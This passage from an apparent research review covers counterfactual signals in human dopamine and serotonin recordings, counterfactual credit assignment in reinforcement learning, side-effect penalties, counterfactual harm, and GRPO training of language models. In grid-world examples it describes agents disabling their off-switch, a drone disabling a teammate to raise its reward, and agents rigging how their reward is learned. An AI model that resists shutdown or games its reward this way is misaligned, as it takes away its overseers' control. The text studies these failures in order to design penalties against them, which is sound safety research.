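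The formula also fits the dopamine data only roughly. It predicts a clear rise for a 70% bet, but the recordings show no significant difference. The two parts may have unequal weights. For example, if the foregone part counted 2.3 times as much as the outcome, the signal would cross zero at a bet of 70% instead of 50%.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The formula can be rearranged as 2br − r. A brain that responded to the player's outcome and, separately, to falling prices would therefore produce the same signal without comparing that outcome with a foregone one. Montague and colleagues also note that subtracting the counterfactual term is equivalent to adding a separate signal that scales with −r.

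The choice of trials makes these explanations harder to separate. For small bets, the analysis included only trials in which the prediction error and the price change had the same sign. The two parts of the formula oppose each other in these trials, which makes them a reasonable place to look for a reversal. But this selection also means that every positive error came with a price rise and every negative error with a price fall. Dopamine was also lower after price rises than after price falls across all trials.

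The volunteers in the scanner also watched markets in which they could not bet. The patients did not watch such markets, although that condition could have shown whether their dopamine responded to prices alone.

The analysis pooled trials across patients. The table covers about 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 trials and excludes those with large prediction errors. Pooling provides enough data to detect small changes, but trials from the same patient are not independent evidence about people in general, and a few patients with strong responses could skew the average.

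Parkinson's disease might have changed the dopamine signal. Montague told PsychiatryOnline that the results may not represent healthy people, but that he expected similar findings in them because the disease leaves decision making largely intact. The patients' betting patterns did not differ significantly from the volunteers', but their dopamine signals could still have differed.

Animal experiments, including recordings of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats, provide good support for the standard theory. Those experiments differ from this one in species, brain region and task, and Kishida and colleagues note that animal experiments had not tested for a counterfactual signal. They suggest that ordinary dopamine neurons may produce the combined signal, or that an unidentified group of dopamine neurons adds the counterfactual part. *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine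 encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites a second human study of risky choices in which dopamine levels also seemed to mix actual and counterfactual information.

### Two systems that share their chemicals

Montague and colleagues propose that the counterfactual part could also come from dopamine released by serotonin neurons. Nerve endings can take up a chemical that their own neurons do not make, a process called cross-loading. In one cited experiment, serotonin endings released dopamine during treatment with L-DOPA. In another, dopamine endings took up serotonin after several weeks of treatment with antidepressants that raise serotonin levels.

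In their model, one system learns about rewards and signals an error δ_P, while another learns about harm and signals an error δ_N. A share α of the dopamine is in the endings of the reward system, and the rest is in the endings of the punishment system. A share β of the serotonin is in the punishment system, and the rest is in the reward system. These definitions imply that

change in dopamine = αδ_P + (1 − α)δ_N

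change in serotonin = (1 − β)δ_P + βδ_N.

The paper's matrix has 1 − β in the dopamine equation and 1 − α in the serotonin equation, which appears to be a slip, but it makes no difference when the two shares are equal. If both shares are 1, dopamine carries only reward errors and serotonin carries only punishment errors.

#### Checking the signs

The overall value of a situation is its reward value minus its harm value, so the difference δ_P − δ_N is the right quantity for updating it. The paper's text suggests that the sum δ_P + δ_N could do this, but a positive δ_N means more harm than predicted. An unexpected shock of size 5 would make the sum +5 and raise the overall value, when it should fall in proportion to 5.

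Later in the paper, Montague and colleagues use the difference as a measure of value and the sum as a measure of salience, or how important an event is, whether it is good or bad. If a surprising reward of 10 arrives with a surprising harm of 10, the difference is 0 and the sum is 20. Cells that receive both chemicals could respond to either quantity.

*Anterior cingulate is a source of valence-specific information about value and uncertainty* (Monosov, 2017) reports many neurons in the monkey brain that signalled predictions about only rewards or only punishments. Other neurons became more active for both, as a salience signal would.

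#### Applying the model to the betting game

To reproduce the dopamine formula, the punishment system's error would have to follow −r(1 − b). After a 10% rise and a 20% bet, the error would be −8, meaning much less harm than predicted. But the player has just missed a gain, so a system that treated missed gains as harmful should have a positive error. The signs are consistent with a system that predicts harm from falling prices, but the signal is then harder to describe as regret.

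Cross-loading also does not explain why the second signal grows as the bet shrinks. Montague and colleagues suggest that the size of the bet may be directly related to how the chemicals mix. If the two errors are +r and −r, and α equals the bet, then the change in dopamine is br − (1 − b)r, as required. But α describes where dopamine is stored, and it would have to change with every bet, even though players took only about 4.5 seconds to place the next one.

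If cross-loading explains the result, the result may depend on medication. L-DOPA is a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, and the experiments that Montague and colleagues cite found cross-loading during drug treatment. In that case, healthy people might show much less of the counterfactual signal.

### Serotonin during the game

Serotonin also reacts at the carbon fibre, so the same recordings contain information about it. In *The Protective Action Encoding of Serotonin Transients in the Human Brain*, Moran, Kishida and colleagues (2018) trained a model on mixtures of dopamine and serotonin to estimate each separately. They applied it to 16 recordings from 14 patients with Parkinson's disease, 11 of whom had also taken part in the dopamine study.

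Serotonin showed roughly the opposite pattern to dopamine. It was higher after negative prediction errors than after positive ones when players had bet 60% or more, and higher after positive errors when they had bet 50% or less. Serotonin was therefore relatively high after a loss on a large bet and after a missed gain on a small one. This fits later experiments in mice, which found that the two chemicals act in opposition.

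The effects were small. At 100 milliseconds after the outcome, serotonin's correlation with the prediction error was −0.07 for large bets and +0.07 for small bets, so the error accounted for about half of 1% of the variation in each case. The team compared serotonin after positive and negative errors at several moments, and only the difference for large bets at 100 milliseconds remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Serotonin was measured ten times a second, so that difference comes from a single time point.

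The pattern also depended partly on the moment chosen as the baseline for the serotonin measurements, and Moran and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. However, an additional analysis that allowed for differences between patients supported the main findings.

The team also re-estimated dopamine with the new model and found the same reversal with bet size, so the reversal does not depend on one statistical method. But they used the same 17 recordings, so this analysis does not show whether the result would hold in other patients.

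The mirror image is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-chemical model. If a player bets everything before a 10% rise, the reward error is +10 and the foregone part is 0. The model then predicts that serotonin changes by 10(1 − β), which cannot be negative. But in the recordings, serotonin fell after positive errors on large bets. The version in which the shares change with each bet gives an exact mirror image if α and β are equal, but it needs the same implausibly fast changes in storage.

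#### Serotonin and the next bet

Moran and colleagues also tested whether serotonin predicted the player's next decision. After a large serotonin response, players who had bet a lot tended to bet less, and players who had bet little tended to bet more (p = 0.04 for the dependence on bet size). Lowering a bet from 90% reduces the possible loss, and raising one from 10% reduces the gain the player could miss. The researchers therefore propose that serotonin protects against both kinds of bad outcome by moving players towards moderate bets.

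This is only a correlation. The team did not change anyone's serotonin, so something else, such as how strongly a player reacted to the outcome, could have affected both the serotonin and the next bet.

### Separate errors for gains and losses

The betting game makes it hard to separate rewards from punishments, because one price change determines both the actual and the foregone outcome. Sands and colleagues used a task in which some options could win money and others could lose it. They also chose patients with essential tremor, which researchers think leaves the dopamine system intact, but only three took part. Each patient learned by trial and error while a fibre in the caudate measured dopamine ten times a second.

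Players first chose among options that paid $1 or nothing, which let them build up some money. The task then added options that lost $1 or nothing. In the last phase, the chances stayed the same but the amounts changed, so players had to work out again which options were best.

The researchers compared two models. One was ordinary temporal-difference learning, with a single error for all outcomes. The other was valence-partitioned learning, in which a reward channel and a punishment channel each learn from their own errors, much like the machine learners with two streams. Suppose a player faces an option with an even chance of its outcome:

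| Option and result | Single error | Reward-channel error | Punishment-channel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could win $1, wins | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Could win $1, gets nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Could lose $1, loses | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Could lose $1, loses nothing | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The single-error model treats winning a dollar and avoiding a loss as the same good surprise. If dopamine responds to them at different times or in different directions, averaging the responses could hide both.

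The results are consistent with this. Under the single-error model, dopamine did not differ significantly between positive and negative errors (p = 0.24 in the preprint). When the researchers modelled punishments separately, it differed between positive and negative punishment errors (p = 0.0045). They also collected behavioural data from 42 healthy adults.

The preprint concludes that dopamine can carry both reward and punishment errors but "may do so" through independent pathways. The published abstract omits "may" and adds that the two kinds of error appear in distinct time intervals. If so, the timing of the dopamine signal could distinguish reward errors from punishment errors for the cells that receive it.

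The evidence for separate pathways is weak because it comes from only three patients. One unusual person would make up a third of the group, and more trials per person would not show how much people vary. The two p-values also do not show that one model is better than the other, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. Measuring dopamine in one place cannot identify the neurons that released it, so the pathways are inferred from the model.

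The results from these patients ease one earlier doubt by suggesting that dopamine can carry more than an ordinary reward prediction error in people without Parkinson's disease. But the task was designed to separate gains from losses rather than obtained outcomes from foregone ones, so it does not test whether their dopamine signal would reverse in the betting game.

### Paying to see what could have been

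People sometimes seek out foregone outcomes even when they can't use the information. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, using a balloon game played in a brain scanner. On each trial, players chose how many times to pump a balloon, up to 12. Each pump added points, but if the number of pumps exceeded a hidden limit, the balloon burst and the player earned no points. Players could then ask to see the limit, but usually had to wait up to six seconds for it.

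The limit was random on each trial, so seeing it could not improve later choices. After a successful trial, the limit would almost always show that the player could have won more. The 38 people in the analysis nevertheless asked to see it after 52% of successful trials and 40% of trials in which the balloon burst. They felt worse after seeing it.

The caudate was more active when players decided to see a foregone outcome than when they decided not to. Both the caudate and the nucleus accumbens were more active when players found out that they could have won more points. Since these parts of the striatum also respond to food and money, Lau and colleagues argue that the striatum has a crucial role in the urge to see foregone outcomes. Such information could then act as a reward whether or not players learn anything useful from it.

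The rise in activity after a missed gain may not contradict the dopamine formula, which predicts a dip, because the two results come from different measurements. After small bets in the betting game, the scan signal was higher following good surprises, while dopamine was lower. Dopamine could also have fallen in the balloon game while the scan signal rose.

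## Rewards measured against what would have happened otherwise

A designer can compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise when calculating the reward, so that an agent is rewarded for the difference it makes. This can show how much each member of a team contributed, or discourage an agent from causing damage. It can also change the agent's goal, depending on which alternative the designer chooses and whether the agent can influence that alternative.

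### Credit in a team

When several agents share one reward, none of them can tell from it how much its own action helped. A difference reward subtracts the result that the team would have had without the agent:

D = G(with the agent) − G(without the agent).

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 work. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) lists applications in congestion problems, network security and sensor networks.

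Suppose three drones can search zones A, B and C, which are worth 6, 4 and 3 points. A zone counts only once, however many drones search it. Drones 1 and 2 search A and drone 3 searches B, so the team scores 10.

| Drone | Zone | Team's score without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 4 |

If drone 1 moves to C, the team scores 13 and drone 1's reward becomes 13 − 10 = 3. The team's score and drone 1's reward both rise by 3, because the score without drone 1 doesn't depend on where drone 1 goes. The subtraction also removes noise. If drone 3 tries C instead of B, the team's score falls to 9, but drone 1's difference reward stays at 0.

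Each difference reward is calculated with the other agents' positions held fixed. Drone 1 or drone 2 could raise the team's score by moving to C while the other stays put, but if both move, the score falls to 7.

The designer also needs to know what the score would be without each agent, which may require a separate simulation for every agent. If an agent cannot be absent, the designer has to replace its action with a default, and a sensible default can be hard to find. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative, the "aristocrat utility", which averages over the actions the agent's current policy might take. However, this makes the reward depend on the policy the agent is trying to improve.

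### The COMA baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this circularity by using the same average as a baseline. In their method, COMA, a central network called the critic sees the whole situation during training and estimates the return Q for any combination of actions. An agent's advantage is

A = Q(actions taken) − Σ π(a′) Q(a′, with the other agents' actions unchanged),

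where the sum runs over the agent's own possible actions a′.

Suppose drone 1 chooses A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time, while the other drones search A and B. The team scores 10 if drone 1 chooses A or B and 13 if it chooses C, so the baseline is 10.75. Choosing C has an advantage of +2.25, and choosing A or B has an advantage of −0.75. The baseline doesn't depend on which action drone 1 took, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update.

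Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as that unit could shoot. The table shows average win percentages. Under the scripted rule, units run into range and attack one enemy at a time.

| Team | Independent learners (better of two types) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
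| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Replacing the central critic's ordinary baseline with the counterfactual one added 4 to 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap for every team except the wraiths, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In three of the four battles, the central critic accounts for more of the improvement over independent learners than the counterfactual baseline does. COMA also did worse than the scripted rule in the last battle.

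Similar methods now assign credit within teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has one model, the "Thinker", help another solve a problem, and compares their result with the solver's result when working alone. The method samples the solver's solo answer independently of the Thinker's current output, so its result can serve as a baseline for the Thinker.

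Other methods cannot rerun the task. One, described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), replaces a single turn of an agent's work with a default and has a language model estimate how the rest of the task would have gone. The survey warns that the estimated credit depends on both the default and the model making the estimate.

A team's rewards alone cannot show which agents contributed to them. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two agents that each output 0 or 1 at random. The reward equals the output the system uses, so it is 1 half the time whether the system always uses the first agent's output or always uses the second's.

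### Credit over time

A single agent faces the same problem with its own past, because it needs to know which earlier actions led to a reward. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, propose counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which gives each action a coefficient for each later reward:

w = P(reward, given the action)/P(reward under the usual policy) − 1.

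(If the same reward can occur several times, expected counts replace the probabilities.)

Suppose an agent picks up a key 20% of the time, then collects apples, and finally reaches a locked door with treasure behind it. It always gets the treasure if it has the key and never does otherwise. For the treasure, picking up the key has a coefficient of 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and leaving it has a coefficient of 0/0.2 − 1 = −1. The key makes no difference to the apples, so both coefficients for them are 0. COCOA multiplies each later reward by its coefficient, so the apples don't affect what the agent learns about the key, whereas they would add noise to an ordinary return.

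A network can learn the coefficients by predicting from a reward which action the agent took earlier. An older method, hindsight credit assignment, makes this prediction from later states instead. In the key task, the state records whether the agent has the key, so the older method treats picking up the key as a contribution to every later state, including those with apples, and the noise from the apples returns.

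Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA and other methods on this task with a distance of 100 between the key and the door. With exact coefficients, COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately. With coefficients learned by a network, it still needed less experience than the other methods, and its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew, while that of the other methods fell. When one type of apple gave the same reward as the treasure, the version of COCOA that identifies outcomes by their reward performed worse, but a version that learned features of the rewarding objects still performed well.

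These were small tasks designed to isolate the credit problem. Errors in the learned coefficients can bias the updates, and the network may be harder to train in complex environments, especially if rewards are rare.

COCOA compares probabilities across all possible circumstances. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a counterfactual more strictly, as what would have happened if the action had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, sowing early may usually improve a harvest, but it makes no difference in a year when hail destroys every crop.

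### How a comparison can change the goal

COMA and COCOA use counterfactuals only to update the policy, and the agent still maximises the original reward. Putting the counterfactual comparison into the reward itself can change the agent's goal.

An agent rewarded for beating the foregone outcome may seek out choices where the alternative is poor. In the earlier example with two rooms of levers, the rich room's levers pay 10 and 9 and the poor room's pay 5 and 0. The best pull scores 1 in the rich room and 5 in the poor room, so the agent learns to enter the poor room.

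An advantage used only in the update avoids this problem. Suppose the agent enters each room half the time and always pulls the better lever. The average return from the corridor outside is 7.5, so entering the rich room has an advantage of +2.5 and entering the poor room −2.5. Inside each room, the agent subtracts that room's own baseline, but this affects only what it learns about the levers. It still compares the rooms using their full returns of 10 and 5.

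Difference rewards have the same weakness when agents act over several steps. Suppose drone 1 can disable drone 2 before the search begins. If it does, the team still scores 10, because drone 1 searches A by itself. But with drone 2 disabled, no drone would search A without drone 1 and the team would score 4, so drone 1's difference reward rises from 0 to 6.

This trick works only if the designer imagines removing drone 1 at the start of the search. If drone 1 is instead removed from the beginning, drone 2 would have been intact and searched A, so drone 1's reward is 10 − 10 = 0. The designer must therefore decide when the imagined world separates from the real one.

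A comparison is harmless if the agent cannot affect the alternative, for example when a language model's answer is scored against a fixed reference answer. It is also harmless if the subtracted terms cancel over time, as in potential-based shaping.

### Penalties for side effects

A robot that is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Since nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, some designers penalise it for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the reward

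r − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase because breaking it would save only a little time. But a robot that is rewarded for making an omelette would still break the eggs.

One possible measure of d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred at no extra cost. Relative reachability solves this by considering every state s that the agent might want to reach:

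d = average over s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and falls as the number of steps needed to reach s increases. An undiscounted version measures only the chance of ever reaching s.

Suppose a room has two vases and the only possible changes are breaking them. When both are intact, the agent can reach all four combinations of broken and intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, and the penalty is 0.75.

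### Interference and offsetting

The baseline state can be the state in which the agent started (the starting-state baseline), the state that would exist if it had never acted (the inaction baseline), or the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

Krakovna and colleagues compared them in two small grid worlds with conveyor belts. In one, the belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off. The table shows the results for the discounted version of relative reachability.

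| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | agent takes the sushi away | agent rescues the vase |
| Inaction | agent leaves the sushi alone | agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | agent leaves the sushi alone | agent rescues the vase |

Taking the sushi away is an example of interference. Once the person eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent stops the person from eating to avoid the penalty.

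Putting the vase back is called offsetting. Suppose the rescue earns 50 points, and the agent loses 2 points for every step on which the vase's condition or position differs from the baseline. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe gives 50 − 30 = 20. If the agent puts it back and it breaks after three steps, the agent gets a higher total, 50 − 6 = 44.

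With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 once for the rescue, leaving a total of 48. On the next step, the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so the agent receives no further penalty.

The stepwise baseline still needs a way to detect delayed effects. A vase is still intact just after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once with its latest action and once without it. The vase breaks only in the simulation with the action, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it there.

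Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes little difference compared with a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for it.

These experiments show which designs create bad incentives, but they are weaker evidence of how useful the penalties are. An agent without any penalty already did well on both belts. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the best β for each penalty in each environment and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A penalty was clearly useful in a third environment, where an agent without one pushed a box into a corner and could not get it back out. Relative reachability prevented this with all three baselines.

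### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability considers every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Their penalty, which defines attainable utility preservation (AUP), is

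penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a or doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

r − λ × penalty/scale,

where the scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Suppose an agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could earn only 4 on one and 9 on the other. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 20. At λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23.

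The auxiliary goals can be random, because actions such as breaking equipment interfere with many goals at once. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what it can achieve on almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

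Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five grid worlds. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or stop a pallet from reaching a person.

| Version | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP, with a model of delayed effects | none |
| AUP without a model | off-switch |
| AUP that penalises losses only | off-switch |
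| AUP with starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with inaction baseline | vase |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

The version without a model failed because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. With a model, the penalty compares disabling the switch with being shut down, so it is much larger.

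The comparison with relative reachability mostly reflects the choice of baseline and the decision to count gains. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices. The results also depend on implementation. Krakovna and colleagues found that penalties with a starting-state baseline stopped an agent from disabling its off-switch, whereas Turner's version with that baseline did not.

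A strong penalty can stop the agent from completing its task. In these worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty divided by the scale is then 1, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore adjusts λ during use instead of fixing it in advance. It replaces the auxiliary values with other scoring functions and provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

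These grid-world results are a proof of concept. AUP should be easier to apply to larger problems than relative reachability because it needs only one set of values per auxiliary goal, but the agent still has to learn those values accurately.

### Counterfactual harm

Side-effect penalties compare states of the world, but a designer may care more about whether an action left a person worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

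They define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility received).

Here the default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

Reversing the subtraction in the same calculation gives the benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the improvement over no treatment. An agent that maximises survival is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight by maximising utility − λ × harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

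Penalising harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return and can add a guaranteed $10. An agent that penalises variance never adds the $10 and prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats losses from ordinary market movements as if it had caused them. An agent that penalises harm never reduces the expected return.

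They also applied the method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data. The dose with the largest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. These figures come from the model, and nobody tested the doses on patients for this purpose.

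#### What the definition requires

The harm calculation needs the strict kind of counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened to the same patient, which survival rates don't show. If half of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do, the share who die because of the treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%. It would be 0 if everyone who died after treatment would have died anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived without it. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived without it and patients who would have died.

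Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can solve this problem in general. For any such objective, some change in the environment makes it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

#### Objections

The choice of default is the most serious practical difficulty. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds a cure causes no harm. If treatment 2 were the only drug available, an agent with λ above 3 would therefore leave patients untreated and accept a survival rate of 50% instead of 80%. Withholding the cure would count as harm if the default were standard medical care. Richens and colleagues accept that the default must suit the situation.

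Philosophers have also objected to defining harm by comparison. If one attacker injures a victim whom a second attacker was about to injure just as badly, the victim would have been no better off without the first attack, so under this definition the first attack did no harm. Richens and colleagues argue that a causal analysis that follows the path from action to outcome resolves such cases.

A rival definition counts an action as harmful only if the outcome falls below a default level of utility and another available action would have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition can label harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for models like the one for aripiprazole.

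The main results concern a single action. An agent that acts repeatedly could reduce its measured harm by first making the default outcome worse, just as drone 1 raised its reward by disabling drone 2.

### An agent that influences what its reward will be

An agent that learns its reward function from people while already acting on it may gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

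If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother amounts to choosing the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process "riggable". It can lead to choices that are worse for every possible goal. Suppose the child loses 2 points by asking the mother. Either a future banker or a future doctor would do better without the loss. But the child still asks the mother, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

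A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function. An agent can still manipulate such a process. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

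Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. If both parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

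They also present a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Judging from the condition, the designer can fix a reference policy in advance and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. In the chess example, the reference policy could be to leave the rule alone. The agent would then be rewarded for winning with its own side even if it reversed the rule, so it would gain nothing from the reversal.

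For the child, the reference policy could be to ask the mother. Her answer would then determine the goal even if the child asked the father, and his answer would matter only as evidence of what she would have said. The child would no longer have a reason to choose the parent who would set an easier goal, but the mother's advice could still be bad. The agent also needs a model of the environment to predict what it would have learned under the reference policy, and errors in that model could give it the wrong goal.

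## Right and wrong answers in language-model training

Difference rewards need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A language model can supply real alternatives by answering the same question several times. In mathematics and similar subjects, a program can check each final answer, and training can favour the answers that did better than the rest.

### Other answers as the baseline

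Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, gives each answer in a group the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, but the advantages are the same, because the subtraction removes any constant shift and the division removes any change of scale. With only two possible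 rewards, a designer therefore can't make failure count for more by increasing the penalty.

The advantages depend only on p, the share of right answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for them that simplify to √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
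|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from that question, whereas a plain reward of −1 would have pushed all eight answers down. Hard questions often lead to groups with no correct answers. A model that succeeds 5% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 66% of groups. With 64 answers per question, it would get them all wrong in 4% of groups. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests sampling more answers where success is rare, but its experiments did not test this because of the computation required.

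Because the group average is only a baseline, the model cannot gain by making its other answers worse. However, dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to questions that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right.

### Learning from only one side

Within each group, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero, so ordinary training doesn't show whether right or wrong answers contribute more to learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training models only on their right answers ("positive sample reinforcement") or only on their wrong ones ("negative sample reinforcement"). They had to switch off the normalisation, because a group of identical rewards would have produced no signal.

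Two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, with eight answers to each problem. They were then evaluated on the percentage of test problems they solved at least once in a given number of tries. The table shows these percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. PPO is an older method that uses a learned baseline.

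| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries | AMC, 1 try | AMC, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

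A model that learned only from its wrong answers did nearly as well as a model trained with GRPO when given one try per problem, and at least as well as it had before training when given 256 tries. Learning only from right answers also improved accuracy on one try, but it made the model's answers less varied, and the model solved fewer problems in 256 tries than it had before training.

The difference was larger for Qwen3-4B. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH and AMC23. After training on wrong answers alone, it scored 94.0% on MATH with one attempt per problem, compared with 93.9% after training with GRPO.

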